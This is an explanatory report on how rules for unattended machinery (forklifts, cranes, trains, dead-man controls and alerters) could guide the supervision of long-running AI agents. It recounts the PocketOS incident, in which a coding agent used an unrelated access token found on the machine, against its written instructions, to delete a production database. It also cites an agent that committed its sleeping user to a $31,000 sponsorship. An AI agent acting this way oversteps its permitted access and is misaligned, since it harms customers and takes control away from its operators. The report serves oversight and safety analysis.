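# Unattended machinery law and the duty to supervise long-running AI agents

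## What are long-running AI agents, and why compare them with unattended machines?

Unattended machinery law is a convenient name for the rules on when a machine may run with nobody beside it, what its operator must do before walking away, and how often somebody must come back to check. These rules are spread across railway regulations, workplace safety codes for forklifts, boiler codes, shipping conventions on engine rooms, financial regulation of trading programs, and road traffic statutes on remotely supervised vehicles. Some are more than a century old.

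AI agents now raise similar questions. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. A long-running agent works for hours or days between human checks. Courts and legislatures have not yet applied most of the machinery rules to agents, so those rules mostly provide analogies, which can suggest but not establish what the law requires of someone who leaves an agent unattended.

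### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email on its own, so ordinary software around it supplies that ability. The software gives the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, and the model produces a request to use one, such as a command that tests a piece of code. The software runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer, the software reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person steps in.

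The user sets the goal and leaves the agent to choose most of the steps. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on liability for agents, Yao (2026) gives the example of a user asking an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter payment details and complete the purchase without further input. At each step it evaluates the last result and may revise its intermediate goals.

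An agent that acts on outside systems needs credentials such as passwords, access keys and card numbers. The operator supplies these, and the outside system generally accepts a valid key with no indication of whether a person or a program is using it. Some operators grant broad access. In the test reported in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow a small phone-app business. The testers gave it administrator rights on a computer, a bank account holding $250, a virtual payment card with $100 on it and an email address. It made 1,129 tool calls, about 47 an hour, and brought in no new revenue.

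Long runs also need memory outside the model and a timer. The memory is needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that save files and other records, recover from failures and resume where they stopped, over days or weeks if necessary. Yao describes OpenClaw, a personal agent that uses a timer. At scheduled "heartbeats", the software starts the model again without a prompt from anyone, and the agent can then send messages on its owner's behalf.

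*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a simple example, in which a small computer with no screen wakes five times a day and starts a coding agent on eight of Holloran's software projects. The agent sorts reported problems, repairs failed tests and writes new features. Holloran then reviews the proposed changes and decides which to merge. OpenAI has tested a more open-ended agent. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays a Wired report, a "Persistent mode" would keep the company's coding agent working until the user put it to sleep, and the agent would create its own follow-up tasks as it worked.

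### How long agents work alone

Published figures on long-running agents measure different things, and the best known measures task difficulty rather than running time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly warns that the number describes how hard a task is. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

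That number has grown quickly. In May 2026 METR cautioned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few tasks that long. METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models in that update can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgement and has no checkable answer.

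An agent may not need a week to do a week of human work. If it worked five times as fast as a person, a forty-hour task would take it eight hours, or one night. But METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a modest time horizon can still run all weekend if somebody gives it a long enough queue.

How far the benchmark results carry over to ordinary work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an account of OpenAI's own data, reports uneven success rates. Without human help, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded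 at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks in one category. An operator who leaves an agent running over the weekend should probably expect some of the work to go wrong.

Direct measurements of running time are scarcer and older. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one in a thousand stretches of work exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a user is at least nominally present, so they exclude scheduled runs like Holloran's, which matter most here.

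According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August, counting a workday as eight hours. Even if every researcher did nothing but watch one agent, about two-thirds of the agents' running time would have no dedicated watcher. Still, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

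### What people trust agents with

Software engineering was the most common use, accounting for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic examined from its public programming interface. The rest included retrieving patients' medical records, installing fixes on live web applications, trading cryptocurrency, monitoring email for urgent messages, and running routine health checks on computer systems.

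Most of this was low-risk. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model made these classifications, and the company could not tell whether some of the actions, including the trades, were simulated. The averages may also understate the risk from unattended agents. An agent that runs overnight makes many calls, so it can take many irreversible actions even if they are a small share of the total.

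Early users trusted always-on agents less than the product descriptions implied they could. Fortune (2026) reported in February that such agents often needed constant monitoring and intervention, especially once the work went beyond low-risk experiments. Models have improved a good deal since then, but the credentials people give them are no less powerful.

### The legal terms

A regulation is a binding rule that a public authority makes under powers granted by a legislature. An inspector can enforce it before anyone is harmed. A technical standard is a specification from an expert body, for instance of how a boiler's controls must respond to low water. Compliance with a standard is voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires it.

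Negligence, by contrast, normally comes into play after the harm. It is civil liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom care was owed. The standard of care is the caution a court expects of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. A duty to guard against a type of harm is likely to arise if a reasonable person could have foreseen it. The injured person generally has to prove the lack of care. Strict liability, which usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, removes that burden and can make a defendant liable even if they behaved reasonably.

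Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, lists what courts consult when setting the standard of care: industry standards and best practice, academic research, official guidance and existing legal requirements. This seems the most likely way for machinery rules to affect agents without new legislation. A judge deciding whether it was reasonable to leave an agent unattended for a weekend might look at how other trades handle absence. The judge would not have to, and a rule written for boilers would be persuasive at most.

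In this report, the operator is the person or firm that starts a machine or agent and is answerable for running it. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent product. EU law uses "deployer" and "provider" for roughly these roles. Holloran is an operator, and Anthropic is the developer of the coding agent on Holloran's computer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when its researchers use its own agents. The distinction matters because the developer largely determines which controls exist, while the operator chooses when to leave and what access the agent keeps.

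### Why look to machine law

A boiler under pressure and an AI agent with a payment card are alike in some ways that matter legally. Nobody can sue either of them, so a court must look for a person or firm to hold responsible for the damage. Both also run while their owner is away and can do harm before the owner can return. In one of Yao's cases, an agent seeking a speaking slot at Davos committed its user to a sponsorship of about $31,000 while the user slept.

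Legislators have begun to address who is responsible for what AI systems do. Yao cites a California statute, AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The statute does not settle how to divide responsibility between operator and developer, or how long an operator may leave a system unattended.

There is some precedent for applying machine rules to AI agents. Interface models its proposal on British law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the occupant towards the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle drives itself. The proposal has five levels of agent autonomy, with a similar shift in responsibility. It mainly concerns who pays after an accident. The older rules for trains, boilers and engine rooms are more useful for prevention, since they set conditions for leaving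 the machine unattended, limits at which it must stop, and intervals between checks.

The main alternative to machinery law is agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law and the economics of delegation help to identify the problems that AI agents create, including hidden information, discretion and divided loyalty. Kolt also asks whether an agent must periodically seek its user's consent and, if so, how often. Agency law is well suited to questions about the scope of an agent's authority, but its usual remedies fit AI agents less well. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring and incentives will be effective for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A human agent can also agree to act for someone and suffer for a breach of duty. Machinery law does not assume that a machine can do either,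 and it sometimes gives a specific number for how often supervision is required.

The comparison also has weak points. The most obvious is that an agent chooses its own steps, while a boiler can do only a fixed set of things. Interface notes that an agent's path to a goal is not pre-programmed, and Yao writes that the harmful path may be one that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Checking an agent before leaving it unattended therefore reveals less about the next twelve hours than checking a boiler would.

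An agent's failures are also harder to list in advance. An engineer can name the main ways a boiler becomes dangerous and fit a limiter, a device that shuts the machine down when a measured quantity passes a set limit. Some agent failures can be handled the same way, for example with a spending cap, but it is less clear what to measure to catch a misleading email or a subtly wrong change to a database.

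The kind of harm also differs. Most machinery rules exist to protect people's bodies and property, whereas most harms from today's agents are financial or informational. Interface points out that tort claims typically require material damage, while losses from agents may be purely economic or involve violations of rights, which are harder to bring within the law. There are exceptions to this contrast. Trading programs cause financial harm and already have their own rules, and Anthropic's sample included tool calls for moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory.

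### A weekend run

An invented example makes the comparison easier to test. A firm starts a coding agent at 18:00 on Friday, and nobody looks at it again until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. The agent takes 120 actions an hour, of which 2 change a live system, meaning one that customers or staff are using. Its pace is about two and a half times that of the Bottleneck Labs agent.

Over the weekend the agent takes 7,560 actions and makes 126 changes to live systems, an average of one every half hour. If Anthropic's 0.8% share of irreversible actions held for this agent, about 60 of its actions would be impossible to undo. That is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's figure comes from a very different mix of work. If the agent misreads its instructions at 19:00 on Friday, an hour after the office empties, it runs for another 62 hours and, at the same rate, makes another 124 live changes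 before anyone sees the mistake.

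## When is a machine unattended, and what must be done before leaving it?

The coding agent in the weekend example runs for 63 hours after everyone has gone home, so it is unattended by any definition. A machine is harder to classify when its operator is across the room, asleep nearby, or watching a screen while doing something else. Machinery rules differ on which of these cases count as unattended. Most also list steps the operator must take before leaving, which regulators call securement.

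### How the rules define attendance

The US forklift rule has one of the simplest definitions of "unattended", and an inspector can check it largely by measuring distance. *Powered industrial trucks*, a standard from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), treats a forklift as unattended when its operator is 25 feet (7.6 metres) or more away, even if they can still see it. A forklift is also unattended whenever the operator has left it and cannot see it, however close they are.

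Line of sight is a little less clear. An engineering firm in Utah asked whether a forklift is still "in his view" when the operator briefly turns away, for example to pick up something for a pallet. OSHA (2018) replied that the standard does not define the phrase but that, given the standard's purpose, a vehicle would normally remain in view during a momentary glance away if nothing blocks the view. OSHA's letters explain existing duties and cannot create new ones, and some states, including Utah, may interpret their own versions of the standard more strictly.

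Under a Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration rule, 49 CFR 397.5, a road vehicle carrying explosives or other hazardous materials is attended if the person in charge is on it, awake and not in the sleeper berth, or is within 100 feet and has an unobstructed view of it. With most hazardous cargo, the vehicle must be attended only on or beside a public road, and the driver may step away for tasks that are a necessary part of the job. A vehicle carrying the more dangerous classes of explosives must also be attended off the road, with some exceptions. The carrier can designate a stand-in who knows what the cargo is. Under official guidance reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Attendance and surveillance of motor vehicles*, a fuel stop operator can be the stand-in, but only if able to perform the required functions.

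Under the *Definitions* for train brakes in the US Code of Federal Regulations, equipment is unattended when it is standing unmanned and a "qualified person" cannot readily control its brakes. US railway law has no distance test, and an unqualified bystander next to the train would not make it attended.

Cranes have the strictest rule of the group. OSHA's construction standard, 29 CFR 1926.1417, forbids crane operators to do anything that diverts their attention while operating, such as using a mobile phone for anything but signals. It also forbids them to leave the controls while a load is suspended, unless the load must hang for longer than a normal lift. In that case, the operator must stay beside the crane and have no other duties, a competent person must decide that it is safe and restrain the moving parts, and barriers must keep employees out of the area where the load could fall. When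 a crane operator asked about becoming incapacitated mid-lift, OSHA (2013) answered that even then the operator may not walk away to find a replacement. An employer who foresees the problem would therefore need to arrange relief before the lift starts.

Under these rules, whether a machine is unattended depends on the operator's distance, line of sight, wakefulness and ability to act. Ability to act seems the most basic, and the other three mostly make it more likely. At an ordinary walking pace, an operator 25 feet away reaches the forklift in about six seconds, and a driver 100 feet away reaches the vehicle in a little over twenty.

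### Is someone with a log window open in attendance?

An operator can stop an AI agent from another country if the software allows, so distance in feet matters little. The closest equivalent is the time between noticing a problem and stopping the agent. The equivalent of line of sight is a display of each action as the agent takes it. A log window can provide this, but a summary at the end of the job comes too late.

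There is some precedent for attending a machine by screen. US federal rules require somebody to attend the loading and unloading of hazardous liquids, and an old rulemaking notice from PHMSA, which regulates hazardous materials transport, summarises official interpretations of that duty. Television monitors could satisfy it for loading road tankers if somebody watched them continuously and the operator was within 25 feet, had a clear view and could stop the loading immediately. For unloading railway tank cars, a signalling system was acceptable if it monitored the unloading as well as a human observer would and could halt the flow or alert the person unloading. If the equipment was known to have failed, a person had to take over immediately.

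Someone who has a log window open but is reading email would probably fail the tanker test, because nobody is continuously watching the monitor. They would also fail the crane test, because email is a diversion. Under the less strict rule for hazardous cargo, a driver who is awake in the cab can read a newspaper and still be in attendance. But that vehicle is usually parked, and a working agent seems closer to the crane because it is in operation.

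OSHA's allowance for a brief glance does not help much either. A parked forklift with its brakes set is unlikely to move while its operator looks away, but the agent in the weekend example acts every 30 seconds, or about 20 times during ten minutes of email. Somebody who checks the log between messages is available to the agent, which has some value, but is not attending it in the sense most of these rules require.

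The answer could change if the software paused before every risky action and sounded an alert. The operator would then be like someone unloading a tank car with an approved signalling system, as long as the software reliably detected which actions were risky. The operator must also be able to respond. A colleague who can read the log but lacks permission to stop the agent or cancel its credentials is not a "qualified person" in the railway sense.

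### What operators must do before leaving

The forklift rule requires more of an operator who moves farther away. An operator who gets off but stays within 25 feet, with the forklift in view, must lower the forks fully, put the controls in neutral and set the brakes. An operator who leaves the forklift unattended must also shut off the power and, on an incline, block the wheels. The marine-terminal version reproduced by FindLaw also requires the power to be off when the operator is more than 25 feet away or can't see the forklift.

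Each step prevents a different kind of harm. Lowering the forks keeps the load from falling, the brakes and blocks keep the forklift from rolling, and shutting off the power keeps a knocked lever from setting it in motion. A nearby operator might stop that movement in time, which is presumably why the rule lets them leave the power on. Similarly, for mining, eCFR's *Securing movable parts* requires buckets and scraper blades to be on the ground when equipment is unattended.

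Trains need more care because they are heavy, often stand on slopes, and have air brakes that leak. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for all train brake systems* requires enough hand brakes to hold unattended equipment, and at least one unless the railroad uses an approved alternative. Railroads must also have a procedure for verifying that the hand brakes will hold with the air brakes released. The version printed by the Federal Railroad Administration (2010) already required railroads to apply enough hand brakes and verify them. Pritchard (2010), in *Technical Bulletin MP&E 10-01*, reminded inspectors that leaving equipment with no hand brakes applied did not comply.

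### Lac-Mégantic

Canada had a similar rule in July 2013, when a badly secured train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars stopped at Nantes, Quebec, at about 22:50 on 5 July. The engineer, who was working alone, parked it for the night on a main track that sloped down towards Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away.

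The train had three kinds of brake. The hand brakes were mechanical and needed no compressed air. The independent brakes were powerful, but they acted only on the locomotives and needed compressed air from a running locomotive. The automatic brakes acted on every car and came on when pressure fell quickly enough in a pipe running the length of the train.

The engineer set seven hand brakes, shut down four of the five locomotives and left the lead one running. Under MMA's instructions, a train of that size needed at least nine hand brakes, tested with all the air brakes released. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the independent brakes still on, so the train would have stayed put almost regardless of how much force the hand brakes provided. The Board later calculated that holding the train took about 146,700 pounds of force. The hand brakes provided about 48,600 pounds, a third of that,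 and the independent brakes provided another 215,500.

The lead locomotive had been running badly throughout the trip and was now producing heavy smoke. The engineer told a traffic controller, and they agreed to deal with it in the morning. At about 23:30, a taxi driver came for the engineer, noticed oil droplets landing on the windshield, and asked whether the locomotive should be left like that. The engineer replied that MMA knew about it, and went to a hotel.

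Ten minutes later somebody reported a fire on the train. Firefighters put it out by cutting off the locomotive's fuel, then switched off the electrical breakers, both in keeping with railway instructions. MMA sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. A second traffic controller knew that no locomotive was running but assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes. The firefighters and the foreman then left. Several people had been beside the train for part of that night, but none was qualified to judge whether it would stay there.

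With no compressor running, air leaked from the system at about 1 pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes, which needed a drop of about 3 per minute. Shortly before 01:00, about an hour after the shutdown, the independent brakes had weakened to about 97,400 pounds and the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the town at about 01:15. About 6 million litres of oil spilled, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people, destroyed 40 buildings and forced about 2,000 people from their homes.

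Other safeguards might have stopped the train. Two locomotives could restart automatically when brake pressure fell, but the engineer had disabled that feature by shutting them down by hand. The lead locomotive also had a device to check that the engineer was alert. Cutting power to such a device usually applies the brakes, but this one was wired directly to the battery, so it stayed on when the firefighters opened the breakers and did not apply the brakes.

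The Board, which does not assign legal fault, identified 18 causes and contributing factors. It concluded that the engineer would have needed 18 to 26 hand brakes to hold the train without help from air brakes, or 15 to 20 given how the train had stopped. MMA's minimum of nine would not have been enough, so testing whether the brakes held mattered more than setting the minimum number. In a trial on a similar train, shutting down four locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took 17 minutes and 20 seconds, only eight minutes more than with seven.

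Crews had parked trains at Nantes this way before without trouble because they had always left a locomotive running, and its independent brakes hid the weakness of the hand brakes. Some other MMA engineers made the same mistake in the test. MMA never examined this engineer on how to carry out the test and never inspected how lone engineers secured trains at Nantes, so it had no good evidence that people followed its written rule, which was reasonable.

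Transport Canada, the regulator, issued an emergency directive on 23 July 2013 that required railways to protect unattended locomotive cabs from unauthorised entry and remove the reverser, a detachable handle that sets the direction of travel and works somewhat like a key. Railways could not leave loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track with a locomotive attached, or move them with fewer than two qualified people. Changes to the permanent operating rules followed, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada noted that they did not appear to include the ban on leaving such trains unattended. In 2014 the Board also recommended more physical defences against runaways, according to its *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*.

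US regulators added a check by a second person. Under guidance from the Federal Railroad Administration (2013), crews leaving trains with certain hazardous cargo had to lock the cab or remove the reverser. They also had to tell a dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set, along with the train's weight and length, the slope and any relevant weather. The dispatcher recorded this, and a qualified employee had to confirm that the train was secured as the railroad required. The agency's *Securement of Unattended Equipment* (2015) made many of the emergency requirements permanent.

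### The PocketOS deletion

A much less serious securement failure involved an AI agent. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live production database that the company's customers relied on.

The founder, Crane, gives the fullest first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It searched for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete stored data. The agent used it to delete a storage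 volume that turned out to hold the production database, which took nine seconds. The volume also contained its own backups, and the newest other copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that could not see their bookings.

The agent's written instructions prohibited it from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the hosting service did not enforce this rule.

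Railway, the hosting company, accepts much of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account and that deletion through the programming interface was immediate. People who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have avoided the problem. Crane writes that every token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating tokens did not make that option obvious.

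Crane was writing before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway later recovered it, according to Crane's message of 27 April, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

Crane does not mention whether anyone was watching the agent. Watching may not have helped, because an observer would have had only nine seconds to read the command, realise that it affected live data and stop it. Better securement, such as a narrower token, a delayed deletion or a recent backup stored elsewhere, would have been far more reliable.

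### Securing an agent

The forklift and train rules are written for machines that stop when the operator leaves. A long-running agent is meant to keep working, so shutting off its power would defeat its purpose. The operator can still apply most of the steps in those rules to whatever the agent can access.

Removing the key corresponds to limiting credentials. An operator would give the agent only the access the job requires, preferably for a short period. Nobody had given the agent the PocketOS token for the task, which suggests that the operator also needs to search the agent's computer for forgotten passwords and tokens and remove them.

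For an AI agent, the equivalent of lowering the load is leaving nothing in a state that would be dangerous if the agent stopped or made a mistake. The operator might finish a half-completed database change before going home, and keep a recent backup in an account the agent cannot access.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a hand brake is a limit that holds even if the agent's software fails or the model does not follow its instructions. One example is a payment card with a small balance, like the one in the Bottleneck Labs test. But a cap on payments does not stop an agent from making commitments, so the agent that committed its user to a $31,000 sponsorship would have needed a different restriction, such as a person's approval before it accepted any offer.

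Written instructions and monitoring programs can be very useful, but like air brakes, they work only while something else keeps working. The lesson from Nantes is to test the stronger controls without them. An operator could bypass the instructions by using the agent's credentials to try a forbidden action, such as deleting data, on a disposable copy of the system. If the deletion succeeds, only the instructions were protecting the real data. Many uneventful nights would not have revealed this, just as they did not at Nantes.

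The US dispatcher procedure would also be easy to copy. Before leaving, the operator would tell a colleague which systems the agent can change, what limits it has and how to stop it. The colleague would check that the limits exist.

Undo periods need to be longer than the absence. With a 48-hour delay on deletions, anything the weekend agent deleted before 09:00 on Saturday would be permanently gone by the time anyone returned on Monday morning. A 72-hour delay would cover the whole weekend.

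How much of this is reasonable depends on what the agent can do. Holloran's agents mostly produce changes that wait for review, which is already like leaving a forklift with its forks on the ground. An agent that can permanently delete live data is closer to a crane with a suspended load. If the crane rule is a fair guide, the agent's operator should either remove that ability before leaving or stay and supervise.

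## How do dead-man controls work, and how do they fail?

A crane operator can faint at the controls, and a train driver can fall asleep there. Trains and ships therefore carry devices that check whether the person in charge can still act. The simplest is a dead-man control, which the operator must keep holding for the machine to run. An alerter, also called a vigilance control, requires a sign of attention at set intervals and stops the machine if none comes. A ship's watch alarm calls other people if the officer on watch doesn't respond, but leaves the ship moving.

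An agent will keep working long after its operator has gone to bed, so the operator might want something like a dead-man control. But accidents have exposed weaknesses in dead-man controls and alerters that would be easy to repeat with an agent.

### Controls the operator must hold

The Tangara, a Sydney passenger train introduced in 1988, had two dead-man controls, and the driver could use either. One was a handle that the driver kept twisted. The other was a foot pedal that the driver had to keep in a middle position, so that pressing too hard or too lightly would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes.

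On 31 January 2003, the dead-man system failed to stop a Tangara train carrying 47 passengers south of Sydney. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, *Waterfall*, the train left Waterfall station at about 07:13 and accelerated at full power. It entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six passengers. The investigators thought it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated. A separate public inquiry determined that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest and that the weight of the driver's legs had kept the pedal in position, according to the NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*.

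The pedal passed a functional test after the crash, but its design was flawed because holding it in place took much less force than setting it. On the six Tangara pedals that investigators measured, setting took 84 to 96 newtons, but the pedal stayed in place until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg object. The specification had no minimum for the holding force. In simulator tests, a person heavier than 110 kg with both feet forward on the pedal could hold it in place without trying, and the driver weighed about 118 kg.

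An instructor at the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had warned it 14 years earlier, in November 1988. The instructor wrote that the weight of their own legs would hold the pedal, and that jamming both feet under a nearby heater also worked. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce the problem. In March 1991 it wrote that a driver's legs alone could theoretically hold the pedal, but only if the driver weighed more than 115 kg. Railway Gazette reports that three later safety reports confirmed the heater problem, and that the head of the inquiry found these reports had been "filed and forgotten". Two senior managers lost their jobs.

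Some drivers also defeated the control on purpose, by wedging the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in every one, although unofficial maintenance practices may explain some of the marks. They also heard of drivers using elastic bands and bags to hold the handle. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from the controls, which may partly explain why they defeated them.

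Routine testing was unlikely to reveal any of this. Drivers checked the basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until an indicator lit up. These tests showed that the pedal responded to a deliberate push, but they didn't cover the important case of a limp leg resting on it. The railway's other protection was the guard at the back of the train, who was probably very tired and had no training in recognising a speeding train.

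This type of dead-man control detects a steady force, which a body or a stick can supply just as an alert driver can. A study for the inquiry concluded that the type of alerter already used on other trains would have prevented the accident. The ministry's investigators agreed that the lack of an alerter had contributed, but cautioned that one could not completely replace a dead-man control, because a train could reach a dangerous speed before the alerter responded.

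### Alerters

An alerter monitors the controls for changes, so a steady weight does not keep it from going off. Since 2017, the US rule (49 CFR 229.140, reproduced by FindLaw) has required a working alerter on any freight locomotive that leads a train at more than 25 miles per hour. Passenger locomotives have a separate rule.

The alerter runs a countdown, which is shorter at higher speeds. The engineer can restart it with a reset button or simply by driving the train. The rule lists six actions that restart it:

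- moving the throttle;
- moving the control for the dynamic brake, which slows the train using its motors;
- moving the horn handle;
- moving the bell switch;
- moving the handle of the automatic brake;
- pressing down the handle of the independent brake to release it.

At least three of these must work as resets at any given time. An engineer busy with the controls may therefore never hear the alarm, while one on a long, uneventful stretch has to press the button.

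An alarm sounds when the countdown ends. On locomotives that entered service from June 2013, a visual warning must appear at least five seconds earlier. If the engineer still does nothing, the alerter stops the train with a "penalty" brake application.

The rule also requires a test before the train leaves its initial terminal or the locomotive takes the lead position. Someone must let the countdown expire and confirm that the brakes apply. This is much better than pressing a pedal until a light comes on, because it checks what happens when the engineer does nothing.

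### Hoxie and automatic resets

At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train passed a stop signal at Hoxie, Arkansas, and hit a northbound one head-on. Both southbound crew members died, and both northbound crew members were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* that the southbound crew had fallen asleep. The engineer's sleep apnoea was inadequately treated, and the conductor worked an irregular schedule.

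The southbound train had an alerter and a horn sequencer, which repeats the long-long-short-long signal that trains must sound at road crossings. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) explains that the manufacturer had wired the sequencer on 40 locomotives so that every blast reset the alerter. The engineer switched the sequencer on nearly five minutes before the collision, and it ran for just over four. Without the resets, the alerter could have sounded in two intervals during that time and, if nobody responded, stopped the train. The engineer then switched the sequencer off, but the trains collided before the alerter could finish a new 53-second countdown.

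The Federal Railroad Administration could not determine whether an alerter alarm would have prevented the crash, and it could not rule out that the engineer had been resetting the alerter by hand. The collision destroyed the lead locomotive's event recorder, so investigators had to rely on equipment in a trailing locomotive. The NTSB, which finished its investigation later, listed the sequencer as a contributing factor, along with the lack of a working system to stop the train automatically.

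The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the alerters were "acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs", as quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015).

The Federal Railroad Administration recommended that all freight railroads check their locomotives and make sure no system resets the alerter without direct action by the engineer. It considered this a legal requirement for locomotives already covered by 49 CFR 229.140. The rule allows a reset when the engineer moves the horn handle, but the engineer triggers only the first blast of an automatic horn sequence, so the later blasts should not reset the alerter.

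### Sugar Valley and resets by reflex

Even when a control requires direct human action, the human may be barely conscious. On 9 August 1990 a Norfolk Southern freight train passed a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another train, killing three crew members. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) attributed the accident to an engineer who was "asleep, distracted, or inattentive".

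The engineer's last recorded action was to move the throttle. The alerter should have activated about 60 seconds later, before the collision, and stopped the train if the engineer had not responded. It did not stop the train, so the Board inferred that the engineer had responded. A sleeping person can react to a familiar signal, and this alerter flashed a bright light about ten seconds before it made a sound. The Board thought that the engineer might have seen the light through closed eyelids and touched a switch, such as the one for the wipers, without fully waking. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

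The NTSB recommended research into alerters that require some thought to reset, but it was aware that such alerters could demand too much. Engineers had often tampered with earlier alerters because the devices were intrusive or interfered with the work.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) explains how the agency dealt with this recommendation and later ones. After a 1997 collision at Delia, Kansas, the NTSB had asked it to require a "cognitive alerter" that nobody could reset by reflex. The NTSB was more optimistic about ordinary alerters after a 2005 collision at Anding, Mississippi, which killed four people. It estimated that an alerter on the train at fault, which had none, would have activated four or five times in the four minutes after the train passed a warning signal. It thought it unlikely that the engineer could have reset the alerter each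 time without becoming more alert. The agency believed that its new rule addressed all of these recommendations, but the rule does not require a cognitive alerter, because a single press of a button still satisfies it.

Some experimental evidence supports the cognitive approach. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* compared a conventional alerter with a simple thinking task in sessions of four or eight hours. With the thinking task, participants had their eyes closed for less of the time in night sessions and reacted faster in day sessions. Each benefit appeared at only one time of day, so cognitive alerters seem promising but unproven.

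More recently, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) looked for habituation, in which people respond less to an alarm because they hear it too often. Their *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* reports that they did not observe it in a short series of pilot studies in a locomotive simulator. This is mildly reassuring, but few engineers took part, and the researchers recommended further observation on working trains. The result also has little bearing on Sugar Valley, because an engineer who resets the alerter promptly while half asleep has not become less responsive to it.

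Cameras might avoid the problem by measuring alertness directly. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tested a fixed camera on nine passenger locomotive engineers during a long, dark, uneventful simulator trip designed to tire them. Five of the engineers also wore eye-tracking glasses. The camera lost track of their faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up, which they did more as they tired, so it worked worst when they were most tired. The glasses slipped, and they lost one engineer's pupils completely for five minutes. Both systems showed potential, but neither was reliable enough for minute-by-minute monitoring.

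### Alarms that call other people

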